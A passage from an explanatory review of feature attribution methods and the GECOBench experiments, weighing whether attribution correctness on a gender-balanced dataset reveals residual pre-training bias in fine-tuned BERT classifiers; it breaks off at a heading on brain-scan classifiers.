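# Attribution Correctness as a Test for Residual Bias in Fine-Tuned Classifiers

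## What it means for an explanation to be correct, and how errors could show bias

Feature attribution methods try to explain a trained classifier's output for a particular sentence or image by giving each word or pixel a score meant to show how much it mattered to that output. Developers use the scores to find faults in their models, and auditors use them to look for bias.

In an early audit, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It was right on 94% of held-out posts, but for the post they examined, the explanation gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words that have no connection to either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

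Some researchers test explanations systematically by building a dataset in which they know beforehand which parts of each input ought to matter. They call those parts the ground truth and measure how closely the attributions match it. This match is called attribution correctness, or "explanation performance" in some papers. Whether a poor match is evidence of bias in the classifier, and in particular of bias left over from an earlier stage of its training, depends on what one means by "correct" and "bias", and on some assumptions that connect the two.

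### A text classifier built from a pre-trained model

Much of the work on text uses BERT, a language model from Google. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained it on about 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia. They selected 15% of the tokens (words or fragments of words) at random, masked most of these, and had the model predict the originals from the text on both sides. This stage, called pre-training, needs no human labels. The resulting weights reflect which words tend to appear near each other in the training text, including which tend to appear near "she" and which near "he".

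The classifier built from this network has three parts. The embedding layer turns each token into a vector, or list of numbers, by adding together vectors for the token itself, its position and its text segment. The attention layers, of which the smaller version of BERT has twelve, each recompute every token's vector by mixing in information from the other tokens in the sentence. The classification layer takes the vector of a special marker at the front of the sentence, which serves as a summary of the whole sentence, and converts it into a probability for each class. These probabilities are $\mathrm{softmax}(CW^T)$, where $C$ is the summary vector and $W$ is the layer's weights. The classifier learns $W$ from labelled examples of the new task, not from pre-training.

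The embedding and attention layers can be frozen, fine-tuned or retrained. A frozen layer keeps its pre-trained weights. A fine-tuned layer starts from those weights and continues training on the new task, while a retrained layer starts from random weights. Devlin and colleagues fine-tune the whole network. In *GECOBench*, Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024) describe the standard practice as training only a new classification layer and freezing the rest, and they compare this with versions that fine-tune or retrain more of the network.

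The choice matters because of residual bias: associations from pre-training that still influence a model after fine-tuning, though the new task gives no reason for them. These associations are stored in the model's layers. A frozen layer keeps all of its associations, a retrained layer loses them, and a fine-tuned layer falls somewhere in between. Inspecting a fine-tuned layer's weights does not show how much it has lost.

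### Scoring the words of a sentence

If a classifier is trained to decide whether a sentence is about a woman or a man, and its training data contain every sentence in both versions, such as "She cooks in the kitchen" and "He cooks in the kitchen", then only the pronoun separates the classes. The ground truth for the first sentence is therefore the word "She". An attribution method, with its scores scaled to add up to 1, might give 0.6 to "She", 0.3 to "kitchen" and 0.1 to the remaining words together. Its mass accuracy, the share that falls on the ground truth, would be 0.6, and the 0.3 on "kitchen" would need explaining.

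Where do such numbers come from? One of the simplest methods is input-times-gradient. Let $F$ be the classifier's output for the class in question and $x_i$ one of the numbers that make up the input. The score is

$$a_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}$$

The derivative measures how steeply the output changes as $x_i$ changes. Since a word enters the network as a vector, the method multiplies each component by its derivative and combines the products into one score per word, for instance by adding them. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes the product as a first-order approximation of how the output would change if the input went to zero.

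The approximation fails where the function is flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$. Between $x=0$ and $x=2$ the output rises from 0 to 1, so $x$ plainly matters. But the rise stops at $x=1$, the gradient at $x=2$ is zero, and so is the score. Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a neutral baseline input $x'$ (for text, usually vectors of zeros) and collects the gradients along the straight line from there to the real input:

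$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so it averages one half. Multiplying that average by the distance, 2, gives a score of 1, which is the whole change in the output. In general, the scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness.

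Four other methods recur in the experiments.

- LIME, from Ribeiro and colleagues, deletes random sets of words, records the classifier's output each time, and fits a small linear model to the results, whose weights serve as the scores.
- SHAP borrows the Shapley value from game theory: it averages, over the possible orders of adding the words, how much each word changes the output when it joins.
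- Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score backwards through the network, dividing each neuron's share among the neurons that fed it. For networks with piecewise linear units, and with bias terms included, Shrikumar and colleagues show that it reduces to input-times-gradient.
- Occlusion removes or blanks out one word at a time and records how far the output moves.

These methods can disagree even when the model is fully known, so "what the model relies on" does not always refer to a single set of numbers. Suppose a model returns the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients assigns the entire output to the first number, because that number determines the minimum all along the straight line from baseline to input. A Shapley calculation gives each number half, because neither can raise the output without the other.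 Sundararajan and colleagues discuss this case and call the preference for one answer "somewhat subjective". They also argued that integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies certain axioms, but other researchers found counterexamples. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) has since derived uniqueness from different axioms, within a limited class of methods.

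### Correct about the data, or faithful to the model

Wilming and colleagues define correctness in terms of the data, without reference to the trained classifier. Under this data-centric correctness, an attribution method may give a feature a score above zero only if that feature is statistically dependent on the label. In the balanced dataset above, "kitchen" occurs equally often in sentences about women and about men, so any score above zero for "kitchen" counts as an error, regardless of how the classifier uses the word.

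Faithfulness is a different standard, which Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* as how accurately an explanation represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. They separate it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation, and they warn against testing faithfulness with human-provided gold labels, because those labels reflect ideas about what the model should do. A ground truth built into a dataset depends less on annotators' judgment, but the warning still partly applies because the experimenters set that ground truth without looking at the model. The faithfulness tests they survey examine the model directly. In erasure, for example, the tester deletes the highest-scoring words and checks whether the decision changes. They also recommend asking how faithful a method is, and for which models and inputs,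 rather than whether it is faithful, because an explanation is an approximation and loses information by definition.

The two standards can conflict. If the classifier relies on "kitchen", a faithful method will highlight that word and score lower on data-centric correctness. A cruder method that always highlighted pronouns would score perfectly and hide the classifier's reliance on "kitchen".

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found much the same split inside a single method, SHAP. To estimate a model's output when only some features are known, SHAP fills in the others, either ignoring correlations between features (the interventional variant) or respecting them (the observational variant). They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, using health survey data on 25,535 people,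 and left out body mass index. In a linear model, a feature's interventional score is its coefficient times its distance from the average, $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, so body mass index scored zero. The observational variant gave it a nonzero score because it correlates with features the model uses.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice between the two variants depends on the application. With a model of loan defaults, they simulated applicants who changed their highest-scoring features to the average value. Following the interventional scores lowered the predicted risk far more than following the observational ones, because changing a feature the model never reads has no effect on its prediction. In a second test, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 genes out of 1,000. Here the observational scores recovered more of the true genes, because the model had picked a few from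 each correlated group and ignored the rest. The method in *ExplainerPFN* (2026) can only be true to the data, because it estimates attributions without any access to the model.

I think faithfulness is usually what matters for finding bias in a particular classifier, since the question is about that classifier. Chen and colleagues point to an exception. A linear model may depend on a sensitive feature that its makers excluded, through other features that correlate with it, and observational scores can reveal this.

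Data-centric correctness in its strict form also cannot expose shortcuts, which are words that predict the label in the training data but are not what the task is about. In the newsgroup classifier's dataset, for example, "posting" was strongly associated with the label, so a method that highlighted it would be correct by this criterion. The criterion can expose reliance only on features that the new dataset leaves uninformative. Experimenters who want shortcuts to count as errors must define the ground truth by what the task is about, so the standard then depends on their judgement as well as the data.

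### Three things called bias

Papers in this area use "bias" for at least three things, one of which is imbalance in a dataset. Wilming and colleagues measure this imbalance by counting how often female, male and non-binary terms occur in the same sentence as other words. A dataset is balanced when each of the three accounts for a third of the total. This kind of bias is a property of the text and doesn't depend on any model.

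Another is when a model relies on associations that its task does not support, such as using "kitchen" to decide that a sentence is about a woman. This includes residual bias and shortcuts like "Posting" or the watermark that researchers found in horse photographs.

The last is unequal treatment of social groups. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, a study of hate-speech detection, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) measure it in two ways. Group unfairness is the gap between groups in accuracy or error rates. To measure individual unfairness, they take one text at a time and replace the social group it mentions with each of the alternatives. They then calculate the difference between the original probability of the predicted class and its average over the altered versions.

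Evidence for one of these is not necessarily evidence for another. A model can keep stereotypes from pre-training even when fine-tuned on a perfectly balanced dataset, and a model that relies on "Posting" may still treat all social groups fairly. In the gender example, changing "She" to "He" should change the answer, so it makes no sense to count that sensitivity as individual unfairness, although it would be a serious defect in a hate-speech classifier.

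### From a misplaced score to a biased model

With these terms in place, the inference from incorrect attributions to bias looks like this:

1. Only the ground-truth features carry information about the label.
2. An unbiased model would rely only on those features.
3. The attribution method shows what the model relies on.

Therefore, if attribution falls on other features, the model is biased.

Wilming and colleagues state nearly all of this argument. Their dataset, GECO, contains versions of each sentence that differ only in gendered words. They write that a biased model might use words like "kitchen" or "car", whereas "unbiased models must only rely on altered words". They conclude that data-centric correctness is indicative of bias in the model. The argument is valid in form, and each experiment that uses or tests it bears on one or more of its premises.

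Experimenters have the most control over premise 1, because they can build the dataset so that everything outside the ground truth is the same in every class. But they can still miss informative words. Wilming and colleagues, for example, test each word's association with the label separately, and they acknowledge that this leaves out words that are informative only in combination.

Premise 2 is that an unbiased model has no use for an uninformative word. This is not generally true, though it seems to me the premise most easily taken for granted. A suppressor variable, for example, is unrelated to the label but helps a model cancel noise in another feature, so there are sound statistical reasons to use it. Wilming and colleagues name suppressors, alongside bias, as a possible cause of low correctness. A classifier may also learn to rely on "kitchen" by accident while training on a small dataset,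 and that flaw would not come from pre-training.

Premise 3 raises an old difficulty. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they could not think of an empirical test that distinguished a misbehaving model from a misbehaving attribution method or from side effects of altering the input. In the latest survey, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) hold that methods applied to a model after training are structurally incapable of certifying that its reasoning is fair, and they cite work in which researchers deliberately built models that fool LIME and SHAP. Certifying fairness is harder than finding a sign of bias, so this does not defeat the inference. But if faithfulness comes in degrees, as Jacovi and Goldberg argue, then the support that premise 3 can give is also a matter of degree.

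An experimenter can replace premise 3 with a weaker assumption by applying one method to several classifiers, say one with frozen embeddings and one with retrained embeddings, and looking only at the difference in scores. The weaker assumption is that the method errs by the same amount on both, so that the errors cancel and the difference comes from the classifiers. Any claim about *residual* bias needs a comparison of this kind anyway, because a high score on "kitchen" in a single model does not show where the model learned the association.

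Attribution errors could show bias, but high correctness does not rule out unequal treatment. Even if all the attribution falls on "She" and "He" and the method is perfectly faithful, the classifier could still make twice as many mistakes on sentences about women as on sentences about men.

A separate literature examines whether explanations are less accurate for some social groups than for others. Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, distinguish between whether an explanation accurately portrays a model's unfairness and whether the explanation method works equally well for all groups. They found that gaps in quality were more likely when the model was complex and non-linear. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured how well simple explanatory models reproduce a classifier's decisions, using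 data from finance, healthcare, college admissions and criminal justice. They found gaps of up to 7% between groups, and a shortfall of up to 21% from the average for disadvantaged groups. In simulations, Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, widened such gaps by giving the model unrepresentative training data for one group, by letting the link between features and outcome differ across groups, and by omitting a relevant variable. Such gaps can arise without pre-training, including in text models. Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Explainability*, trained the language models BERT and GPT-2 from random weights on GECO's balanced sentences alone, and more than 80% of the runs still showed a significant difference between male and female sentences in the faithfulness, complexity or stability of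 the explanations. They did not measure data-centric correctness, so the result does not refute Wilming and colleagues, but it does mean that a difference between "she" sentences and "he" sentences cannot by itself be attributed to what a model learned in pre-training.

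## A gender classification test for BERT: GECO and GECOBench

Wilming and colleagues look for residual bias in BERT by comparing classifiers that keep different amounts of its pre-training. They train the classifiers on GECO, their gender-balanced dataset, then apply attribution methods and measure how correct the attributions are. They call this procedure GECOBench. They released a first version in June 2024, with only male and female sentences. The journal version of January 2026 adds non-binary sentences and one more model, but omits several tests from 2024 that are directly relevant to bias.

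### Sentences in three versions

Wilming and colleagues took the sentences from plot descriptions on the Wikipedia pages of the 100 most popular books on Project Gutenberg, an archive of mostly old literature. They chose classic novels because old plots tend to put women and men in traditional roles, and a classifier can reveal a stereotype only on sentences that give it the opportunity. From more than 19,500 candidates, they kept sentences with a human subject, a main verb in the third person singular and at most 30 tokens. Four annotators then marked and rewrote the gendered words by hand, because GPT-4 had been inconsistent at identifying names, genders and human subjects.

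This left 1,610 base sentences, each with a female, a male and a non-binary version. There are two datasets. In the subject-only dataset, the annotators changed only the words that give the gender of the grammatical subject, so "She touches the heart of her Aunt" becomes "He touches the heart of his Aunt". In the all-words dataset, they changed every gendered word, so the male version is "He touches the heart of his Uncle". Each dataset has 4,830 sentences, 3,864 for training and 966 for testing. The classifier's task is to identify which version it has been given.

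The subject-only task is harder because the classifier has to distinguish the subject's gender from that of other people in the sentence, such as a male subject's aunt. The subject-only data is also slightly less balanced. By the co-occurrence measure, its male, female and non-binary shares are about 0.36, 0.33 and 0.30, compared with a third each in the all-words data. Wilming and colleagues attribute the difference to the gendered words they left unchanged and to labelling errors.

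Wilming and colleagues illustrate the purpose with a sentence in which "she" cooks dinner in the kitchen while "he" repairs the car outside. In the all-words treatment, the sentence would appear once with "she" in both places, once with "he", and once with "they", so neither "kitchen" nor "car" would indicate the class. If the attributions still highlight "kitchen", the classifier has presumably learned its association with gender elsewhere, most likely from the books and Wikipedia articles used to pre-train BERT.

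### The statistical association property

The ground truth rests on the criterion behind data-centric correctness, which Wilming and colleagues call the statistical association property. Writing $s_j$ for the score of feature $X_j$, $Y$ for the label and $\not\perp$ for "is not independent of", the condition is

$$s_j > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; X_j \not\perp Y$$

A method may therefore highlight only the words in the set $F = \{\, j : X_j \not\perp Y \,\}$. Each sentence comes with marks $h_j$, where $h_j = 1$ if word $j$ is in $F$ and $h_j = 0$ otherwise.

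Under this condition, only words associated with the label may receive a score, but not all of them have to. This is sensible, because a classifier that uses "She" can identify the label without also using "her".

In practice, the marks follow the annotators' changes. As a check, Wilming and colleagues correlated each word with the label, and "he", "she", "his" and "her" were consistently among the most correlated words in both datasets. Gendered words and informative words do not match perfectly, because the non-binary version also changes "touches" to "touch", so the verb also indicates the label.

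*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) reports that a wide range of popular attribution methods lack the property, and argues that without it they cannot reliably serve the purposes people use them for, such as finding faults in a model. This is a reason to benchmark attribution methods, but it also makes it harder to infer bias from a failed test, because a method that lacks the property can highlight an irrelevant word even when the classifier has no stereotypes.

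### Mass accuracy, worked through

Before marking an explanation, GECOBench reduces it to one non-negative number per word. BERT represents each token by 768 numbers, and a gradient method produces a score for each of them. Wilming and colleagues add these up, drop the sign of the result, and divide by the total for the sentence. Where BERT has split a word into pieces, they add the pieces together. Mass accuracy is then the sum of the scores on marked words:

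$$\mathrm{MA} = \sum_{j=1}^{d} s_j h_j, \qquad \sum_{j=1}^{d} s_j = 1$$

Here $d$ is the number of words. Suppose that a method produced the following scores, which are invented, for the sentence about the aunt.

| | She | touches | the | heart | of | her | Aunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented score | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Mark, subject-only data | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
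| Mark, all-words data | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With the subject-only marks, mass accuracy is 0.40 + 0.15 = 0.55. With the all-words marks, "Aunt" also counts, so the same scores give a mass accuracy of 0.75.

Uninformative scores do fairly well on this sentence. If every word gets 1/7, mass accuracy is 2/7, or about 0.29, with two marked words and 3/7, or about 0.43, with three. The 0.75 on the all-words marks is therefore a smaller relative improvement over uniform scores (1.75 times) than the 0.55 on the subject-only marks (1.9 times). The baseline also depends on sentence length. In a 20-word sentence with two marked words, uniform scores give only 0.10, so a result of 0.25 would be 2.5 times the baseline.

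The measure is lenient about omissions, in keeping with the one-way condition. A method that puts 0.9 on one of two marked words and nothing on the other scores 0.9. The measure is much less lenient about small stray scores, because it takes absolute values, so they add up and can't cancel out. Suppose "She" has a raw score of 1 and every other word has a stray score of 0.1, positive or negative. On the subject-only marks, the seven-word sentence gets 1.1/1.6, or 0.69. A 25-word sentence with the same two marked words gets 1.1/3.4, or 0.32, although the score for "She" is still ten times the size of any other.

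For comparisons between classifiers, Wilming and colleagues divide by the result for a baseline model:

$$\mathrm{RMA} = \frac{\mathrm{MA}}{\mathrm{MA}_{\text{baseline}}}$$

They use this relative mass accuracy to define explanation bias. The baseline is BERT without any training on the new task. If that model scored 0.30 on the example sentence and a fine-tuned one scored 0.75, relative mass accuracy would be 2.5. Both scores are based on the same sentences and marks, so sentence length and the number of marked words affect both parts of the fraction. This makes the ratio easier to interpret than either raw score.

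### Six models, eight methods and two baselines

Five of the six models are versions of BERT. One is the zero-shot baseline just described, in which every layer is frozen. The other four have a new classification layer and differ in how Wilming and colleagues handled the layers beneath it. The sixth model is a small network with a single attention layer, trained from random weights on GECO alone. It cannot have residual bias because it has no pre-training, so they use it as their point of reference. The accuracies are averages over five training runs.

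| Model | Embedding layer | Attention layers | Accuracy, all-words (%) | Accuracy, subject-only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot BERT | frozen | frozen | 65.2 | 56.6 |
| New classification layer only | frozen | frozen | 98.7 | 90.2 |
| Retrained embeddings | retrained | frozen | 99.8 | 96.6 |
| Fine-tuned embeddings | fine-tuned | frozen | 99.8 | 97.4 |
| Fine-tuned embeddings and attention | fine-tuned | fine-tuned | 99.7 | 98.8 |
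| Small model without pre-training | retrained | retrained | 99.5 | 85.1 |

The small model's result on the subject-only data had a standard deviation of 14.6 percentage points across runs, compared with less than one point for all the other trained models.

Wilming and colleagues applied eight attribution methods with their default settings. Input-times-gradient, integrated gradients and LIME work as described earlier. Saliency uses the gradient without multiplying it by the input. Guided backpropagation passes a gradient back through the network but discards the negative parts on the way. DeepLift compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a reference input. Kernel SHAP and Gradient SHAP both estimate Shapley values. Kernel SHAP fits a linear model to the outputs for altered sentences, and Gradient SHAP averages gradients at random points between a baseline and the input.

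Two further sets of scores give a floor and a ceiling. The floor is random noise. The ceiling, which they call Pattern Variant, is the covariance between a word and the label across the dataset:

$$s_j = \mathrm{Cov}(x_j, y)$$

In this formula $x_j$ is the word's tf-idf value, a standard weight that is higher the more often the word occurs in a sentence and lower the more common it is across all sentences. "She" has a large covariance with the label because it occurs in only one class, and "kitchen" has none. The calculation doesn't use the classifier, so it gives the same scores for any classifier and, like a method that always highlights pronouns, cannot reveal a classifier's bias. It is a good ceiling for data-centric correctness in GECO, where the relation between words and labels is mostly linear.

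### What the scores were

No attribution method reached the maximum score. On the BERT models, integrated gradients did best relative to random noise on both datasets, with LIME and Gradient SHAP also among the top methods. For most methods, mass accuracy stayed below 0.25 on the subject-only data but often exceeded it on the all-words data. Wilming and colleagues connect the difference to the subject-only data having fewer informative words and to the classifiers being less accurate on it. Having fewer informative words also lowers the score that noise would get, which explains part of the gap. In the 2024 version, though, only integrated gradients, LIME and Gradient SHAP clearly beat noise on the subject-only data. The others did about as well as noise or slightly better.

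The BERT models differed most clearly on the all-words data. The two models with retrained or fine-tuned embeddings had higher mass accuracy than both the model with only a new classification layer and the model with fine-tuned embeddings and attention. The small model scored higher than every version of BERT, with input-times-gradient coming very close to the maximum score.

Versions of the paper differ on how regular the pattern is. In 2024, Wilming and colleagues wrote that it was hard to see a reliable trend across the training schemes on either dataset, apart from the advantage of the two embedding models on the all-words data. In the journal version, they divide by the zero-shot result and describe a consistent pattern on both datasets.

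### The case for reading this as bias

Wilming and colleagues conclude that data-centric correctness is "indicative of model bias" and that BERT's embeddings contain a significant amount of this bias. Their argument is stronger than it may seem from the final sentence alone.

A classifier cannot easily learn from GECO to associate kitchens with women, because every sentence containing "kitchen" appears in every class. BERT brings such associations from its pre-training, and Wilming and colleagues cite earlier measurements of its gender bias. The trained versions of BERT share an architecture and learn from the same sentences. They are also almost equally accurate on the all-words data, so those with less correct attributions have not simply failed to learn the task. Wilming and colleagues apply the same attribution methods to all of them, so errors common to every model cancel when the models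 are compared. The remaining difference is how the pre-trained layers are treated. Attribution moves towards the pronouns when the embeddings are changed, and it is most concentrated there in the one model that had no pre-training.

GECOBench goes further in its discussion, saying that models which base their decisions on unaltered words "have learned stereotypical associations". If that were true, mass accuracy would be a practical test for residual bias, because a developer would need only a balanced dataset and a good attribution method, without a list of stereotypes to look for.

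### More fine-tuning, lower correctness

On this account, changing more of the pre-trained network should leave less bias and raise correctness, and Wilming and colleagues report a clear dependency on the number of fine-tuned layers. But the model with fine-tuned embeddings and attention does not fit this pattern. It had the most layers adjusted of the models that started entirely from pre-trained weights, yet on the all-words data its correctness is lower than that of the model with fine-tuned embeddings alone. Accuracy cannot explain the drop, since the two models' accuracies are 99.7% and 99.8%. In the 2024 version, the mass accuracy of the model with fine-tuned embeddings and attention was about as low as that of the model with only a new classification layer.

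The training details suggest a possible defence. Wilming and colleagues chose a separate learning rate for each scheme, which sets how far the weights move at each step, so that every model would reach the same accuracy threshold. The rate was 0.01 for fine-tuned embeddings and 0.000005, which is 2,000 times smaller, for fine-tuned embeddings and attention. The second model's embeddings may therefore have hardly moved, which would explain its low correctness if the bias is in the embeddings. Wilming and colleagues do not report how far the embeddings moved, so this remains a guess. The separate rates also weaken their argument, because the schemes differ in learning rate as well as in which layers they train.

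Another possible explanation does not involve stereotypes. When the attention layers are frozen, the model can learn the new task only by changing the classification layer and the embeddings. An easy way to do this is to make the vectors for "he", "she" and "they" stand out. Input-times-gradient multiplies those vectors by the gradient, so larger vectors can produce larger scores for the pronouns, regardless of how the classifier uses "kitchen". When the attention layers can also change, they can learn part of the task, so the pronouns' vectors need not stand out as much. The small model has only one attention layer, so it may also rely heavily on its embeddings. This explanation is a conjecture, but it fits the whole ranking on the all-words data, including the drop that bias does not easily explain.

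Even the result for retrained embeddings is hard to trace to gender. Random starting weights erase everything BERT's embedding encoded about the word "kitchen", including its connection to cooking and houses. If attribution to the word then falls, the loss of a stereotype is only one possible reason. In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed a narrower intervention, which Wilming and colleagues mention as related work. It finds a "gender direction" in word vectors and removes it from words that ought to be neutral. If mass accuracy rose after only that direction was removed, the case for gender bias would be much stronger.

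### Unequal accuracy and an unequal reference

On the subject-only data, accuracy rises from 90.2% with only a new classification layer to 98.8% with fine-tuned embeddings and attention. The error rate therefore falls from about one sentence in ten to about one in eighty, although Wilming and colleagues describe the classifiers as equivalent in accuracy and count everything above or close to 80% as successful learning. The less accurate models may spread their attributions more widely because they have learned the task less well. Wilming and colleagues' 2024 results support this explanation. Mass accuracy was clearly lower when they included misclassified sentences than when they used only correctly classified ones, especially on the subject-only data. Differences between models on that dataset are therefore weak evidence of bias.

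The relative scores have the same problem because they use the zero-shot model's result as the denominator. That model classifies 65.2% of the all-words sentences correctly, but it has not been trained to look for pronouns. When a trained model puts 2.5 times as much attribution on the marked words as the zero-shot model does, much of the improvement may come from learning the task, and the relative score doesn't distinguish this from a loss of bias. Comparisons among the four trained versions of BERT are safer because they share the same denominator, which cancels.

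The small model differs from BERT in more than its lack of pre-training. It has one attention layer instead of twelve, uses 64 numbers per token instead of 768, and trained for 200 passes through the data instead of 20. Attribution methods may work better on a shallow network because a gradient passes through fewer layers and information from one word has fewer opportunities to end up in another word's vector. A better reference would be a network of BERT's full size, trained on GECO from random weights. Dhaini and colleagues trained such networks but measured other qualities of the explanations, so the comparison that would settle this is still missing.

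### Checking against a separate measure of bias

If mass accuracy indicates bias, it should agree with some measure of bias that does not involve attributions. The journal article reports no such measure for its classifiers. The 2024 version has three, of which the most useful is the average prediction difference. For each pair of sentences, Wilming and colleagues took the probability that the classifier gave to "male" for the male version and the probability that it gave to "female" for the female version, and averaged the absolute difference:

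$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|\,p(\text{male}\mid x_i^{M}) - p(\text{female}\mid x_i^{F})\,\right|$$

This should detect the stereotype in question. If "kitchen" pushes a classifier towards "female", the classifier's confidence will be higher on the female version, say 0.99, than on the male version, say 0.93, and the pair will contribute 6 percentage points. The all-words results from 2024 can be compared with the models' ranking by mass accuracy.

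| Model | Order by mass accuracy | Average prediction difference (points) | Male sentences correct (%) | Female sentences correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model without pre-training | highest | 0.81 | 97.5 | 93.9 |
| Fine-tuned embeddings | second | 1.07 | 98.8 | 97.1 |
| Retrained embeddings | third | 1.60 | 99.5 | 97.9 |
| New classification layer only | low | 1.78 | 100.0 | 98.4 |
| Fine-tuned embeddings and attention | similarly low | 0.17 | 99.8 | 99.0 |

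In the first four models, the prediction difference grows as correctness falls. This gives some support to Wilming and colleagues, although the changes from one model to the next are small compared with the variation between runs, which was 0.87 points for retrained embeddings. The last model does not fit the pattern. It is by far the least biased of the five by prediction difference but at or near the bottom by mass accuracy, so a developer who used attribution correctness to choose the fairest model would have rejected it.

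The prediction difference also has a weakness. A classifier that is nearly certain of everything will show almost no difference, because both probabilities are close to 1, yet it might still rely slightly on "kitchen". Wilming and colleagues attribute the same model's low figure on the subject-only data to its higher accuracy. On the all-words data, where accuracies were comparable, they found the same pattern in weaker form. The only direct comparison available therefore gives mixed results, though the exception does not prove that this model is free of stereotypes.

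The gap between male and female sentences is a less specific measure, and it gives yet another ranking of the models. The small model, which has no pre-training and the highest mass accuracy, has the widest gap on the all-words data, at 3.6 points. Wilming and colleagues suggest that its lower overall accuracy and small training set could explain this. Whatever the cause, the model they use as a bias-free reference is free of *residual* bias but not of all bias.

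For the third measure, they replaced each BERT classifier's classification layer with the layer BERT originally used to predict masked words, then calculated a score from its predictions on male and female sentences. They saw no strong difference between the two. The score rose for models with changed embeddings, which they interpret as a change in bias. But the prediction layer had learned to work with the old embeddings, so changing them would alter its output whether or not gender was involved.

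*Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (2025) measures bias more directly, using the probabilities that a model gives to words such as "he" and "she" in a masked position. The bias score for that pair was 1.27 in the smaller version of BERT. Continued pre-training on text in which both genders appear equally often reduced it to 0.08, and reduced the score for "his" and "her" from 2.51 to 0.36, without loss of performance. A cleaner experiment than retraining the embeddings would be to train a new classification layer on GECO for BERT before and after this treatment, then compare mass accuracy. The two models would have the same architecture and a similar knowledge of English, but very different measured bias.

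### Differences between "she" and "he"

The journal article makes a second claim, that BERT's gender bias leads to "residual asymmetries" in the attributions. This suggests a comparison of male and female sentences, but the article reports mass accuracy only for the two together. The comparison is in the 2024 version. For each marked word, Wilming and colleagues took the difference between its score in the female sentence and the score of its counterpart in the male sentence:

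$$\Delta s = \left|\, s(x^{F}) - s(x^{M}) \,\right|$$

The differences were noticeable, especially on the subject-only data. They were significant for most methods and training schemes under a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether paired differences tend to go in the same direction.

Asymmetry can arise without pre-training, so Wilming and colleagues cannot conclude from GECO's balance alone that any remaining asymmetry must come from it. A classifier with two classes can use "he" as its only cue and label every other sentence female, which would give "he" a high score in male sentences and "she" a low score in female ones. Which pronoun it relies on may depend only on the random starting weights. The networks that Dhaini and colleagues trained from random weights also treated male and female sentences differently in most runs, though on other measures of explanation quality. Differences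 in the scores of marked words would also not by themselves show that the classifier uses "kitchen" or "car".

A one-cue classifier would also distort mass accuracy. It identifies a female sentence by the absence of its cue, so every word in the sentence may get a score near zero. GECOBench still scales the scores to add up to 1, which magnifies any noise and spreads it over the sentence. Correctness would then be low even though the classifier uses only a pronoun.

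### Suppressors, stereotypes and noise

Wilming and colleagues give two possible reasons why the methods fall short of the ceiling, attribution to suppressor variables and bias in the model, but their design cannot distinguish between them. In the subject-only data, "Aunt" is an obvious candidate for a suppressor. It appears in all three versions of the example sentence, so it carries no information about the label. But a classifier that responds to all the female words in a sentence could use "Aunt" to subtract the ones that do not belong to the subject. The benchmark would count any attribution to "Aunt" as an error, even though the classifier would be doing what the task requires. Comparing training schemes does not separate the two explanations either, because changing the embeddings could easily change both how a model handles such words and any stereotypes it has learned.

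In the all-words data, the gendered words agree in gender and this suppressor disappears, so that dataset is the better place to look for bias. The attributions are still noisy, though. In the one sentence that Wilming and colleagues show in detail, several methods gave some attribution to every token, including the full stop. Apart from "she", the word they single out is the name "Bella", and neither a name nor a full stop is much like "kitchen". They do not report which unmarked words received the misplaced attribution overall, and they warn that developers cannot tell whether an attribution that looks like a flaw comes from model bias or from other artifacts of the data.

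The sign of the scores would help distinguish the explanations. A stereotype about kitchens should push the classifier towards "female" in every version of a sentence. "Aunt", used as a suppressor, should push it towards "male", to offset the female word. Noise should have no consistent sign and be as likely to appear on "of" as on "kitchen". GECOBench drops the signs before it calculates mass accuracy, and then treats all unmarked words alike. But Wilming and colleagues have released the trained models and generated explanations from the 2024 experiments, so someone could calculate signed scores for a list of stereotyped words and a matched list of neutral ones, and see whether the difference shrinks when the embeddings are retrained.

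The 2024 version of GECOBench also proposes a more thorough remedy as future work: pre-training language models on text with an artificial bias of known size. One could then compare two models that differ only in the planted association and see whether correctness is lower in the model that has it.

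## Brain-scan classifiers pre-trained on photographs or on scans

Some of the same researchers ran a precursor to the BERT test in medical imaging. In *Benchmark data to study the influence of pre-training on explanation performance*, Oliveira, Clark and colleagues (2023) trained networks to classify brain scans and measured how pre-training affected the correctness of the attributions. Oliveira, Wilming and colleagues (2024) published the same experiments in a journal as *Benchmarking the influence of pre-training on explanation performance in MR image classification*. The classification task has nothing to do with social groups, so if pre-training can lower correctness here, low correctness in a text classifier is not by itself a sign of social bias.

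### Artificial lesions in real scans

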